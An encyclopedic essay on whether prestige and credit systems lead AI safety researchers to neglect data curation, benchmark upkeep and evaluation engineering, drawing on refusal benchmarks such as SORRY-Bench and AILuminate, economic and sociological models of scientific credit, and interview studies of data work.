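# Research prestige and the neglect of data and evaluation work in AI safety

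## What the claim says and which work it concerns

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Much of the field is experimental. Researchers give a model tasks or requests, record what it does, and draw conclusions about how dangerous it is or how well a safeguard works. These experiments require datasets (collections of examples for training or testing a model), evaluations (procedures for finding out what a model can do or tends to do) and software to run them.

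Critics hold that the field rewards data and evaluation work less than method papers, whose main contribution is a new algorithm, training technique or way of analysing models. On this view, publications, jobs and standing go to people with new methods and ideas, so too few researchers collect data or maintain tests, and safety research rests on weaker foundations than it should. The complaint began in machine learning generally. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) drew on interviews with practitioners and described data work as often the least prioritised part of a project. In 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made a related point about test software, writing that much of the engineering behind serious evaluation is "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team".

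### The people behind a refusal rate

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that a model refuses, and companies report such results when they release a model. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. A public benchmark, which is a reusable evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, is easier to trace to its creators than these company results.

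In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 complied with 35% of 440 unsafe requests, compared with 12% for the same-sized Llama 2, which is a year older.

To decide what counts as an unsafe request, the team first pooled ten earlier datasets by other researchers and had GPT-4 sort the contents into a draft list of topics. Four authors then read whatever did not fit and revised the list, repeating this until they all agreed that its 44 topics needed no more changes. The older datasets covered the topics unevenly, with many requests about fraud and few about self-harm, so the team wrote new requests for the topics that had too few until each had ten. Only 26 of the final 440 requests are identical to one in the older datasets.

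Six authors then read 7,040 responses and marked each as compliance or refusal. The team trained a small language model on 2,640 of those labels to judge later responses in their place, and checked it against the other 4,400. The model scored 81 out of 100 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after discounting matches due to chance. A cruder method, searching responses for stock refusal phrases, scored 37. A team using the cruder method could well have published different refusal rates for the same models.

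The work also included running 56 models, where seemingly trivial details can change the results. Llama 2 and Google's Gemma complied 7 to 30 percentage points more often when the test left out the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message to those models. A reader of the final table could not tell this kind of mistake from a real weakness in the model.

The paper names nearly everyone whose work went into it. It lists sixteen authors, including the six labellers, and names five more people in the acknowledgements. It also cites the makers of the ten older datasets.

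Larger projects divide the labour differently. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, uses to grade chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard. Three outside suppliers provided most of the 24,000 test prompts. MLCommons chose them from more than 25 candidates after six full proposals and two rounds of interviews, using five scoring criteria. Fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts to check whether they were realistic. Raters from two contracted companies labelled sample responses. Three raters labelled each response, and the majority decided. Those labels were then used to train the models that evaluate responses automatically.

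About a hundred people appear as authors, ranked as main authors, contributors or chairs. Yet the account of how MLCommons picked its suppliers names none of them, and the account of the labelling names neither the two companies involved nor the people who read the responses. The description of the test software lists six components but no programmers, though some of the programmers may be among the authors. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the exact judge models secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to the test, but this is a weaker reason for leaving out names. Names were not always left out, either. When Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts for a side study, the acknowledgements named nine of its staff.

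These two benchmarks suggest that authorship depends more on how people are employed than on the work they do, though two cases are too few to generalise from. Six people became authors on one project through labelling, while the raters on the other were mentioned only in a line of the methods section.

### Five kinds of work

The debate often merges jobs that call for different people and leave different traces. At least five need separating.

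- Data curation is deciding what goes into a dataset and what comes out of it. The search for gaps in the ten older refusal datasets was curation.
- Dataset documentation is a written record of where data came from, how people made it, what it is fit for and what its known faults are. AILuminate's suppliers, for example, had to state for each prompt whether a language model had helped to write it.
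- Creating a benchmark means fixing the tasks and the scoring and publishing them for others to use.
- Upkeep is the continuing work of fixing, updating and supporting a dataset, benchmark or tool after its release.
- Research engineering is building and running the software on which experiments depend. It includes evaluation infrastructure, the shared software, task environments and records that let many people run evaluations in the same way.

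"Data work" is a wider term for collecting, selecting, labelling, cleaning, documenting and maintaining data, and so it cuts across several of these.

Inspect, a toolkit that AISI released to the public in May 2024, is a well-known example of research engineering. Researchers can use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. It also needs a safe place to run model-written code, a way to audit and pay for calls to model providers, and computers large enough to host the models.

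Upkeep is less familiar. One example is the maintenance of Inspect Evals, a companion project to Inspect that offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented it as joint work by the institute, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Arcadia Impact, which managed the library in its early years, aimed to cover the evaluations that safety researchers need, keep them reliable, and deal quickly with problems that users report.

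*StrongREJECT*, an evaluation in the Inspect Evals library, gives a model 324 forbidden requests and has a second model judge the answers. Answers the judge marks as refusals score zero, and the others score the average of two ratings, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing. In February 2026 the maintainers corrected how the software picks a judge when the user has not named one. The fix is far too small for a paper, but it determines which model scores the answers.

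Some upkeep is needed because the software around an evaluation changes. According to the notes for Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), one evaluation does not run on newer versions of Python because a package it needs does not install there. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library, though the package's listing still names the AI Security Institute as author. The maintainers accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance, but others can report faults and send logs.

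Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced a harder set of test conversations, modelled on difficult cases from real use, after its older tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models did so well on them that the tests no longer showed much progress.

A field can have plenty of one kind of data or evaluation work and too little of another. Xie and colleagues drew on ten existing datasets for refusal and related behaviour and cite others, so researchers do not seem to avoid making benchmarks. That abundance may make upkeep worse, because each new benchmark has to be maintained. The quality of a dataset can also differ from the quality of its documentation, since careful curators may release data without recording what they did, and bad data may be fully documented. Engineering may be strong at an institute that employs engineers and weak in a university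 group that relies on scripts. An audit that finds poor documentation is therefore not evidence that benchmarks are scarce, nor is a large number of benchmark papers evidence that their code still runs.

### How research earns credit, and where safety research happens

Credit here means recognition for a piece of work, such as authorship, citations, awards or jobs. Prestige is the standing a person or group builds from past credit, and it affects how others receive their later work and applications.

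Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, with NeurIPS and ICML among the largest. In peer review, a few other researchers, usually unpaid, read each submission and judge whether it is sound, new and important enough to accept. Many authors also post a preprint on the server arXiv, where anyone can read it before review is over. Later papers cite the work they build on, and hiring committees may look at how many citations a researcher has. One common summary is the h-index, the largest number n for which a researcher has n papers with at least n citations each.

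All these measures count papers. A benchmark paper can score very well on them, because people who run the benchmark usually cite it. A repaired scorer or a cleaned dataset adds nothing to an h-index unless somebody writes it up. Since 2021 NeurIPS has had a separate submission route for data and evaluation work, but the work must still be written up as a paper.

Safety research fits this system only in part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes quite different conditions at companies, universities and nonprofits. Transformer's main funder also pays for much safety research. Companies have the strongest models and the most computing power, but they control what their staff publish. One former OpenAI employee recalled policy, legal and communications staff combing through drafts, and said the prospect of a refusal shaped which projects people took on. Universities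 offer more freedom but much less money; the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which study or test advanced models, rely largely on donors. Government institutes such as AISI make up a fourth group.

Many safety researchers post their work first, or only, on LessWrong, an internet forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too long for work on the newest models. Adam Gleave, founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, said researchers have less reason to publish at a conference if their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

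People in AI safety work under different reward systems. A doctoral student needs papers, an engineer at a government institute is paid to build tools, and a company researcher may not be allowed to publish at all. The claim could therefore be true of the student but false of the engineer.

### Four links to test

Put in order, the critics' argument runs:

1. Data and evaluation work earns less credit than work on new methods.
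2. People respond by avoiding it.
3. The field therefore gets less of this work, or gets it done worse.
4. Safety suffers.

Plausible testimony supports the claim about credit. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), an interview study from a neighbouring field, one participant compared peers who publish three papers a year with a student who may spend months on engineering with "no clear roadmap to getting a paper". The claim would be weakened if data and evaluation papers brought their authors as many citations, awards and job offers as method papers that took similar effort. Effort matters here because a well-cited dataset may have taken as much time to make as several papers. Comparing only papers would also miss upkeep altogether.

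Whether researchers avoid poorly credited work is a separate question. Another participant in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* did field work but played it down, presenting it as part of an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance. If many people did such work despite poor credit, that would be evidence against avoidance. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect, which points that way, although the figure does not show how many were paid or how many came back after one small fix. If people stayed away for other reasons, such as the cost of labelling or a lack of access to models, that would be evidence against poor credit as the cause. The clearest evidence would come from seeing whether people choose different work when credit rises. If they don't, credit was not what held them back.

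Even if researchers avoid the work, the field may still get it done. MLCommons bought its prompts and labels from contractors. One good shared tool can also replace many private ones. Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". A small number of people doing the work, or a small share of papers, is therefore not enough to establish a shortage, since neither figure measures how much work the field needs. Faults would be better evidence, such as datasets with no record of their origin, benchmark code that does not run, and wrong labels. If audits found few such faults and users could get the evaluations they wanted, that would be strong evidence against the third link.

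The hardest step to establish is that poor data and evaluation work makes people less safe. Evaluation code can fail silently. In *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, zihaoliu points out that a bug in the test script can make a model look safe when its safety training is not working. The missing formatting markers in the SORRY-Bench experiments show that such effects can be large. But a wrong result does harm only when somebody relies on it, for example to release a model or to choose between two safeguards. If developers compare several evaluations and catch the bad ones, or if the errors are too small to change any decision, then poor data and evaluation work wastes effort without making anyone less safe.

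One link in the claim can also be false while the others are true. Suppose that benchmarks were badly broken because expert labelling was too expensive, and that developers had relied on them. The danger would be real, but prestige would have little to do with it, and giving benchmark authors more awards would not fund the labelling.

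## How rewards for credit could produce neglect: the theory

The critics' argument depends on researchers following credit, and on the field losing useful work when they do. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have modelled both steps, mostly with laboratory science or ordinary firms in mind. In some models, ambitious scientists divide their labour better than selfless ones would, but in others ambition draws people away from work that nobody counts. Which result applies to data and evaluation work depends largely on whether that work can bring any reward to the people who do it.

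### Being first and being known

In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton described the basic rule of scientific credit. Under this priority rule, the first person to publish a discovery gets nearly all the recognition. Merton's evidence was the long history of disputes over who was first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that scientists now claim discoveries through peer-reviewed publication, so the journal's standing and the number of citations affect how much prestige a discovery brings.

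The rule has a sensible economic purpose. Once a finding is public, anybody can use it, and the person who made it cannot charge them. Recognition gives scientists a reason to make findings and publish them anyway.

The priority rule gives scientists much less reason to check or repair what others have published. Romero is concerned with replication, which means repeating an experiment to see whether the result comes out the same. Reviewers read a paper's methods but do not rerun its experiments, so the author gets credit before anyone knows whether the finding holds. In one large psychology project, only about 39% of published findings replicated. The biotechnology company Amgen repeated 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research and could reproduce 11% of them. The studies that failed had about as many citations as those that held up. These figures show that credit did not follow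 reliability in those fields. They are weaker evidence that the priority rule caused the failures, since Romero also lists selective reporting, dropped data points and fraud among the causes of false findings.

Upkeep is similar to replication. The maintainers who corrected how StrongREJECT's software picks a judge were not the first to discover anything, nor were they competing to be.

Merton later described how fame affects who gets credit when several people have a claim to it (*The Matthew Effect in Science*, 1968). He drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happens both when they write a paper together and when they make the same discovery independently. Merton named it the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in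 which those who have plenty receive more. One laureate preferred to be listed last on joint papers, because when the famous name comes first, "everyone thinks the others are just technicians".

The advantage also builds on itself, because recognition brings better facilities and more promising students, who help to produce more recognition. Six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those that went to future Nobel laureates. As Merton acknowledged, some of that gap must reflect talented students choosing famous universities.

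The interviews are better evidence than complaints from overlooked scientists would be, because the laureates were describing an unfairness that had benefited them. But the interviews do not compare equal work by famous and unknown scientists. Merton suggested making that comparison using citations to simultaneous discoveries, and admitted that almost nothing was known about how often journal editors favoured familiar names.

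Merton also saw a use for the effect. A chemist at the time read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a respected name was one way to choose among them. It may similarly help if attention settles on a few well-known benchmarks, because results are easier to compare when everyone runs the same test. But people who join later to maintain such a benchmark are at a disadvantage, because users keep citing the original paper and remembering its authors.

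Prestige can also shape what researchers think is worth doing. Laureates told Zuckerman that their teachers had given them a taste for important problems. One said that a distinguished chemist had steered students away from "endless detail" and from work that merely improved accuracy. A student who learns this may avoid upkeep without considering how it would affect their career.

### How ambition can divide labour well

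The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the best-known argument that chasing credit can be good for science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give the better chance. But if every chemist chooses X-rays and the method doesn't work, the whole community fails, because nobody has tried the other one.

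In the simpler version of the model, a method's chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people using the method, p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Each additional person raises the chance by less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the methods will work, which simplifies the algebra.

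Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, each chemist using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it. As more chemists use X-rays, each one's chance of winning falls, and at some point a chemist does better by switching to the less promising method. Chemists keep switching until the chance of winning is about the same with either method.

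In an invented example with 100 chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.1. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of success. Prize-seekers would settle at about 63 on X-rays and 37 on models, which raises the chance to 79%. The best possible split, 53 and 47, is less than half a percentage point better.

Kitcher also considers cases that turn out less well, where a method achieves little until enough people use it. A chemist who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so everyone can stay stuck on the popular one. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole staff at once. Evaluation infrastructure may well have the same problem. One volunteer cannot keep 200 evaluations running in their spare time, but a small team with a manager perhaps can.

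The philosopher Michael Strevens extended the argument to the priority rule itself. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) argues that giving all the credit to the winner distributes effort efficiently when the first success brings nearly all the benefit. Society then benefits most when researchers concentrate on the approaches most likely to succeed, though not all on one. As Romero explains the argument, a rule that rewards only winners draws more people to the stronger approaches than a rule that rewards every programme for its expected value.

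Both arguments are about people competing to make the same discovery. Credit for that discovery can draw people to an unpopular way of making it, but not to work that only helps others make it. Suppose one of Kitcher's chemists offered to calibrate the X-ray machines for everybody else. This might considerably raise the community's chance of success, but the calibrator could not win the prize. If everyone cared only about the prize, nobody would take the job, however valuable it was.

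Strevens' condition also fits discovery much better than maintenance. A second team that finds a molecule's structure adds little, but the tenth correction to a benchmark can be as useful as the first, and software that ran last year may need more work to run today.

### Effort that nobody can measure

Economists reached a similar worry by studying pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In a standard example, a school can pay teachers by their pupils' test scores but has no comparable measure of whether they make pupils curious. If the bonus for scores is large, teachers will take time from everything else.

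In a simplified version of the model, a worker divides time between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The employer pays a rate a for each hour's worth of results on the first task and b on the second. If a is larger than b, the worker does best by spending all the time on the first task. When nobody can measure the second task, b is zero, so even a small bonus for the first draws all the worker's time away from the second. Real tasks are rarely so interchangeable, and in the general model the shift may be only partial. But it goes in the same direction whenever spending more time on one task makes time on the other more tiring.

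Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus. People then have no reason to favour the task that the employer can measure, and the arrangement works if they are willing to put in a reasonable amount of effort without a bonus. Another solution is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, so that a bonus in the first cannot draw effort away from the second.

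Papers and citations are easy to count. Maintenance also leaves records, such as code changes and closed bug reports, but counting them is a poor way to measure its value. A one-line correction that changes every score an evaluation produces can matter more than a thousand lines of tidying that change none.

The model fits science imperfectly because it has one employer who sets the rewards. A university department could stop counting papers, but its doctoral students would still have to apply for jobs at places that count them.

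### Decline without cynicism

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that research standards can fall even if no researcher is calculating their own advantage.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false results, but also fewer studies. Laboratories are rewarded for publishing, and positive results are easier to publish. From time to time an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a new laboratory, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes. Over many rounds, average effort falls and the share of false findings rises. This happens because careful laboratories publish less and so found fewer new laboratories, even though no laboratory in the model cheats or decides to cut corners. When Smaldino and McElreath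 let laboratories replicate one another's work and penalised those whose findings failed to replicate, the decline slowed but did not stop.

They also looked for signs of the process in real research. Studies in the social and behavioural sciences had, on average, about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real but small effect, and this had not improved over roughly fifty years, despite repeated warnings from methodologists. That is consistent with the model, but also with simpler causes, such as the cost of recruiting more participants.

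Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan later built a related model to study the fear of being beaten to publication, as ASU News reported in *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021). In their simulations, stronger rewards for being first led scientists to use smaller samples, and better rewards for coming second reduced the damage. According to the team's own account, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, eLife and the PLoS journals already offer such a reward by publishing findings identical to ones in print. Making each study harder to start also improved reliability in the simulations, because scientists then had less to gain from rushing out many small studies. If the same is true of benchmarks, tools that make them easier to build could lead to more benchmarks and less care for each.

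None of these simulations includes upkeep, but the argument could extend to it. Suppose two research groups have each released a benchmark. One spends a day a week answering users and fixing faults, and the other spends that day on its next paper. The second group publishes more and places more of its students in good jobs, and those students run their own groups the way they learned. Neglect could spread this way even if everyone involved sincerely believes that upkeep matters. But this kind of selection takes time and AI safety is a young field, so a habit of neglect there might just as well come from machine learning, where many of its researchers trained.

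### An illustration with 100 researchers

A small worked example shows how much depends on the size of the reward. The numbers are invented and describe no actual field.

Of 100 researchers, m maintain shared tools and the rest write papers. With no maintainers, each author produces one unit of research. Each maintainer raises every author's output by 0.02 units, so total output is

(100 − m)(1 + 0.02m).

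With no maintainers, this comes to 100. It peaks at 112.5 when 25 people maintain tools and 75 write papers. Beyond that point, losing another author lowers it by more than adding another maintainer raises it.

Now let people choose their work by credit alone. An author gets credit for everything that appears in the author's own papers, which is 1 + 0.02m. A maintainer gets a share s of the gain that the maintainer makes possible for others, which is s × 0.02(100 − m). People switch from the worse-rewarded job to the better one until both bring the same credit. Setting the two amounts equal gives

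m = (2s − 1) / (0.02(1 + s)).

| Share of the gain credited to maintainers (s) | Number of maintainers | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 100 |
| 0.75 | about 14 | about 110 |
| 1 | 25 | 112.5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 108 |

When s = 1, the maintainer's credit equals what they add to other people's work, and the author's credit equals what the field would lose if they stopped writing. People who pursue their own credit then produce the best result for everyone, as they nearly do in Kitcher's model.

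The result at s = 0.5 is less obvious. The first person to take up maintenance gives up one unit of research and adds about two units to the work of others, so the field gains. But a maintainer who gets half the credit for those two units is no better off than before, and would be worse off with any less. In this example, nobody does maintenance even when maintainers can get credit for nearly half of what they contribute.

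Credit can also be too high. At s = 1.5, 40 people maintain tools and only 60 are left to use them. Output is still higher than with no maintainers, but lower than with 25.

The best value of s depends on whether crediting a maintainer reduces the authors' credit. The example assumes that it does not. Citations can work this way, since authors lose no credit by citing the software they used. Jobs and prizes are different, because giving one to one person means not giving it to another. If every unit credited to a maintainer is instead subtracted from the authors' total, the best value of s is 0.75. At s = 1, half the field would become maintainers, and output would be back at 100. A hiring committee that wants to reward upkeep therefore cannot assume that full credit for every improvement would be harmless.

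### Launching a benchmark and keeping it working

So far the example has treated work on shared tools as one job with one reward, but in practice creating a benchmark and maintaining it can bring very different amounts of credit.

Launching a benchmark brings a paper, which collects citations from users and also from people who only mention it in a survey of earlier work. That credit may well exceed the benefit to other researchers, so launching could have an s above 1 in the terms of the example. A tenth benchmark for refusals can still bring its creators a paper when the first nine were good enough for most purposes, and the upkeep it later needs does not reduce their credit.

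Upkeep is likely to be well below that, since it seldom leads to a paper. Users who benefit from a repair will probably cite the launch paper, and the Matthew effect makes this more likely when its authors are well known. So the people who launched the benchmark may get some of the credit that maintainers earn.

The same system of rewards could therefore give a field too many new benchmarks and too little maintenance of existing ones. More credit for "evaluation work" in general could make this worse. If the extra credit goes mainly to new papers, more people will launch benchmarks, and there will be more to maintain with nobody extra to do it. The theory only makes it plausible that launch papers gain credit regardless of the state of their code, but citations to safety benchmarks can show whether they do.

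### Why credit might do no harm

Besides Kitcher's chemists, defenders of the credit system can point to sharing. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen argues from a game-theoretic model that scientists who care only about credit will in many cases share their work widely without being forced to, even though rivals could use their data and code. This would help explain why so many teams release datasets at all. But releasing a dataset takes much less work than supporting it for years, and an early release can secure the credit whether or not support follows.

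The desire for recognition may also lead people to support good standards. *An economic model of scientific rules* (2006) concludes that scientists who seek recognition have an interest in rules that tend to select good theories, and in stricter rules if they also care about the truth. The economist Max Albert has another explanation for high methodological standards, which Strevens discusses in *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms* (2011). In Albert's account, scientists build on one another's results and so prefer reliable ones, which rewards the people who produce them.

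This reply has some force for benchmarks. A researcher whose next three papers rely on a test wants its scores to be right, and may well abandon a test that keeps breaking. But if a hundred groups use the same test, each can want it fixed and still hope that another will spend the week fixing it. The reply is stronger where faults are easy to notice, because users will leave a program that crashes but may keep using one whose wrong scores go unnoticed.

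Salaries offer a way round credit. In the worked example, an organisation that hired 25 maintainers and paid them well enough to stay would reach the peak of 112.5 even if s were zero. Kitcher's laboratory head and Holmström and Milgrom's separate job descriptions point to the same solution. Case histories are needed to show whether salaried evaluation teams have managed this in practice. One difficulty in principle is that someone has to decide to fund the posts, and a funder who judges organisations by their papers may not. Another is that the staff may one day want to move to an employer who looks for papers.

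Finally, people have reasons other than credit for doing this work. Some enjoy making software reliable, some feel responsible for a tool they released, and some repair a tool because they need it. Kitcher lists perseverance and personal loyalty among the motives that can improve a community's division of labour. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled scientists who differ in how they search. They found that in many fields a mixture of mavericks, who search independently, and followers is ideal, partly because the mavericks make the followers more productive. A theory in which everyone has the same motives can miss such benefits.

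Differences between researchers matter a lot in the worked example because it needs only 25 maintainers. If a quarter of researchers liked the work enough to do it without credit, the field would reach its best output whatever the rest cared about. This is plausible in AI safety, since many people enter the field because they are worried about its subject. But the same worry could also draw them to whatever research seems most urgent, and maintenance seldom seems urgent until something fails.

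### What the theory leaves to observation

The models show that the pursuit of credit can lead to neglect, but not that it has done so in AI safety, because their conclusions depend on quantities that nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

How much neglect the rewards for credit produce depends partly on the share of credit that maintainers receive, and on how strongly researchers respond to credit, as opposed to salary, interest or concern about AI. It also depends on whether the same people could do either maintenance or paper-writing. If good maintainers would never have written papers, and good authors would make poor maintainers, changing the credit for one job will move few people into it.

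The most important quantity may be how much upkeep improves other people's research. The worked example assumed that each maintainer adds 0.02 units to every author's output. If each adds 0.03, the ideal number of maintainers rises from 25 to about 33. If each adds 0.01, the ideal number is zero, and 25 maintainers would reduce total output to about 94. A lack of maintainers therefore doesn't show that a field is losing output. It is losing output if each maintainer would add 0.02 but get too little credit, but not if each would add only 0.01, in which case authors are right to leave the work alone.

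## Interviews and workplace studies of undervalued technical work

For decades, sociologists have observed and interviewed technical workers in laboratories and archives to learn how much recognition they get and how they respond to it. More recently, computer scientists have interviewed people who build datasets for AI. None of these researchers studied an AI safety team, but they describe the pressures on data work in much more detail than the models of credit can.

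### Technicians and data cleaners

Technical workers went without credit long before anyone counted citations. In *The Invisible Technician*, Shapin (1989) searched the writings of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle for mentions of his laboratory workers. Paid assistants operated the air pump, looked after the furnaces and often wrote down the results, but Boyle seldom named them. They were most likely to appear in his accounts when something had gone wrong. Shapin attributed this largely to rank, since readers trusted a gentleman's word about an experiment and a servant's word added little to it. If that is right, changing how universities count papers may not be enough to give technical workers more standing.

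Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky observed technicians at work in university biology laboratories (*In the Backrooms of Science*, 1994). The technicians turned cells and instrument readings into data that scientists could use, and spent much of their time preventing or solving problems. They learned things about the materials and machines that the scientists did not know. The scientists depended on this knowledge, but the technicians gained little status from it.

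In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) compared many kinds of work, including domestic service, instead of studying one workplace. They argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people judge it by indicators such as a finished product or obvious effort. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, picks out three situations from their article, in which people may see the product but not the worker, the worker but not the product, or neither. For example, both are hidden when a contract rater's labels train a secret judge model. Star and Strauss also warned that making work visible can let managers watch it more closely. This might well happen at a laboratory that began counting bug fixes to reward them.

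Jean-Christophe Plantin studied work that is closer to AI. *Data cleaners for pristine datasets* (Plantin, 2018) draws on fieldwork among the staff who clean and curate datasets at a major American social-science archive. The archive's procedures made each person's work visible so that colleagues could review it, but hid it from people who downloaded the data, because the archive wanted every published dataset to look "pristine".

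Plantin took part in data processing at an American archive for six months. *The data archive as factory* (Plantin, 2021) compares the job to assembly-line work. Processors followed a strict sequence of steps at a fast pace, learned few substantial skills and had little meaningful involvement in what they produced, though they found ways to resist the routine and the speed.

The archive's work was invisible and often unrewarding, but it got done because the archive employed people to do it and had procedures for checking the results.

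Building a benchmark also involves work that users never see. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) observed and interviewed researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Part of the study covers the making of a benchmark dataset of daily activities. Its makers needed common standards for the activities, for turning them into data, for labelling them and for scoring models. Engdahl found that these standards held only because people kept doing "less-visible alignment work", the effort to keep everyone cooperating (unrelated to AI alignment).

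### How a data cascade develops

The best-known interview study of data work in AI is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research. They held semi-structured interviews with 53 people between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each.

Of the interviewees, 23 of 53 lived in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 lived or worked mainly on projects in the United States, and 14 in East and West African countries. Twenty-eight worked at startups, 16 at large companies and nine at universities. Most were AI engineers or startup founders. They built systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, assessing loans and finding crop disease, where mistakes can hurt people.

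Sambasivan and colleagues introduced the term data cascades for "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". A cascade usually begins early in a project, when people define or collect the data, but they notice it much later. By then, a good deal of other work may depend on the faulty data, which makes the problem harder to fix.

One project in India used a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the records behind the model left out most poaching attacks. The usual test, which checks a model's predictions against data held back from training, would not have exposed this because the held-back data comes from the same records and has the same gap. Once the model was in use, wildlife patrollers told the team that the predicted locations were wrong. The team learned about the missing attacks only after working with the patrollers. Meanwhile, the predictions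 could have sent an already overstretched force to the wrong places and left poachers free to operate elsewhere.

Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to discover. Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four types.

| Source of the cascade | All 53 | India | East and West Africa | United States |
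|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world conditions that differ from the training data | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

In one case, a traffic camera shifts slightly in bad weather, and the model can no longer detect violations. In another, a medical robotics project lost four months of data because collaborators had changed the format without understanding how others used the data.

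These figures count the people who described such a problem to an interviewer. The study gives no comparable figure for failures that began in the model or the software, so it does not show that data causes more trouble than other parts of a project. It suggests that much of the trouble is avoidable. The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work at each step, stayed close to people who knew the subject, documented their data clearly and monitored new data as it came in. One fish-farming team's notes even included the time of a lunch break, which later helped the team save a large part of a dataset.

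### What practitioners said about credit and money

The study's title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. The quote comes from a short passage that contains most of the study's evidence about prestige. Practitioners said that working on models was the way to gain standing and advance. Papers about models brought citations, which made people competitive for jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward.

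Sambasivan and colleagues do not say how many of the 53 held this view. The 32.1% figure for conflicting rewards is mainly about a different group, people who collected data for AI developers and wanted different things from what the developers wanted. Nurses, wildlife patrollers and farmers often had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, without adequate pay for it. One community health worker in India lost interest after finding that the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was. Some field workers made data up. Paying more did not always solve the problem, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data.

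The findings on pay in Sambasivan and colleagues' study mostly concern data collectors, and the study does not compare the salaries of model builders and data specialists. It also has little evidence on promotion. The researchers recommend that employers reward data collection, documentation and repairs when they promote people, but interviewees did not describe this as an existing practice or complain that it was missing.

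The interviews also point to causes that would remain even if data work became prestigious. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data, and deadlines left little time to improve it. University courses used small, clean datasets, so graduates had never learned to collect their own. Yet 74% of interviewees had to collect data from scratch, and many said they were unprepared. In the poaching case, the developers seem to have lacked knowledge that the patrollers had, and nothing in the account suggests that the developers skipped data work because it would not lead to a publication.

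Some practitioners admitted tuning their models to impress clients at demonstrations without improving the data. These admissions are more convincing than complaints about other people's priorities because they reflect badly on the speaker. But they are evidence more of commercial pressure than of academic prestige.

Interviews with people who publish datasets provide better evidence about academic credit. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people from universities and companies who had built datasets intended to be fair, for instance by representing more parts of the world. One told them that "data is kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Another said the discipline placed little value on datasets as contributions. Participants felt that curating fair data did not count as significant work, and few conferences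 gave dataset papers priority, although NeurIPS and some others had introduced separate tracks for them.

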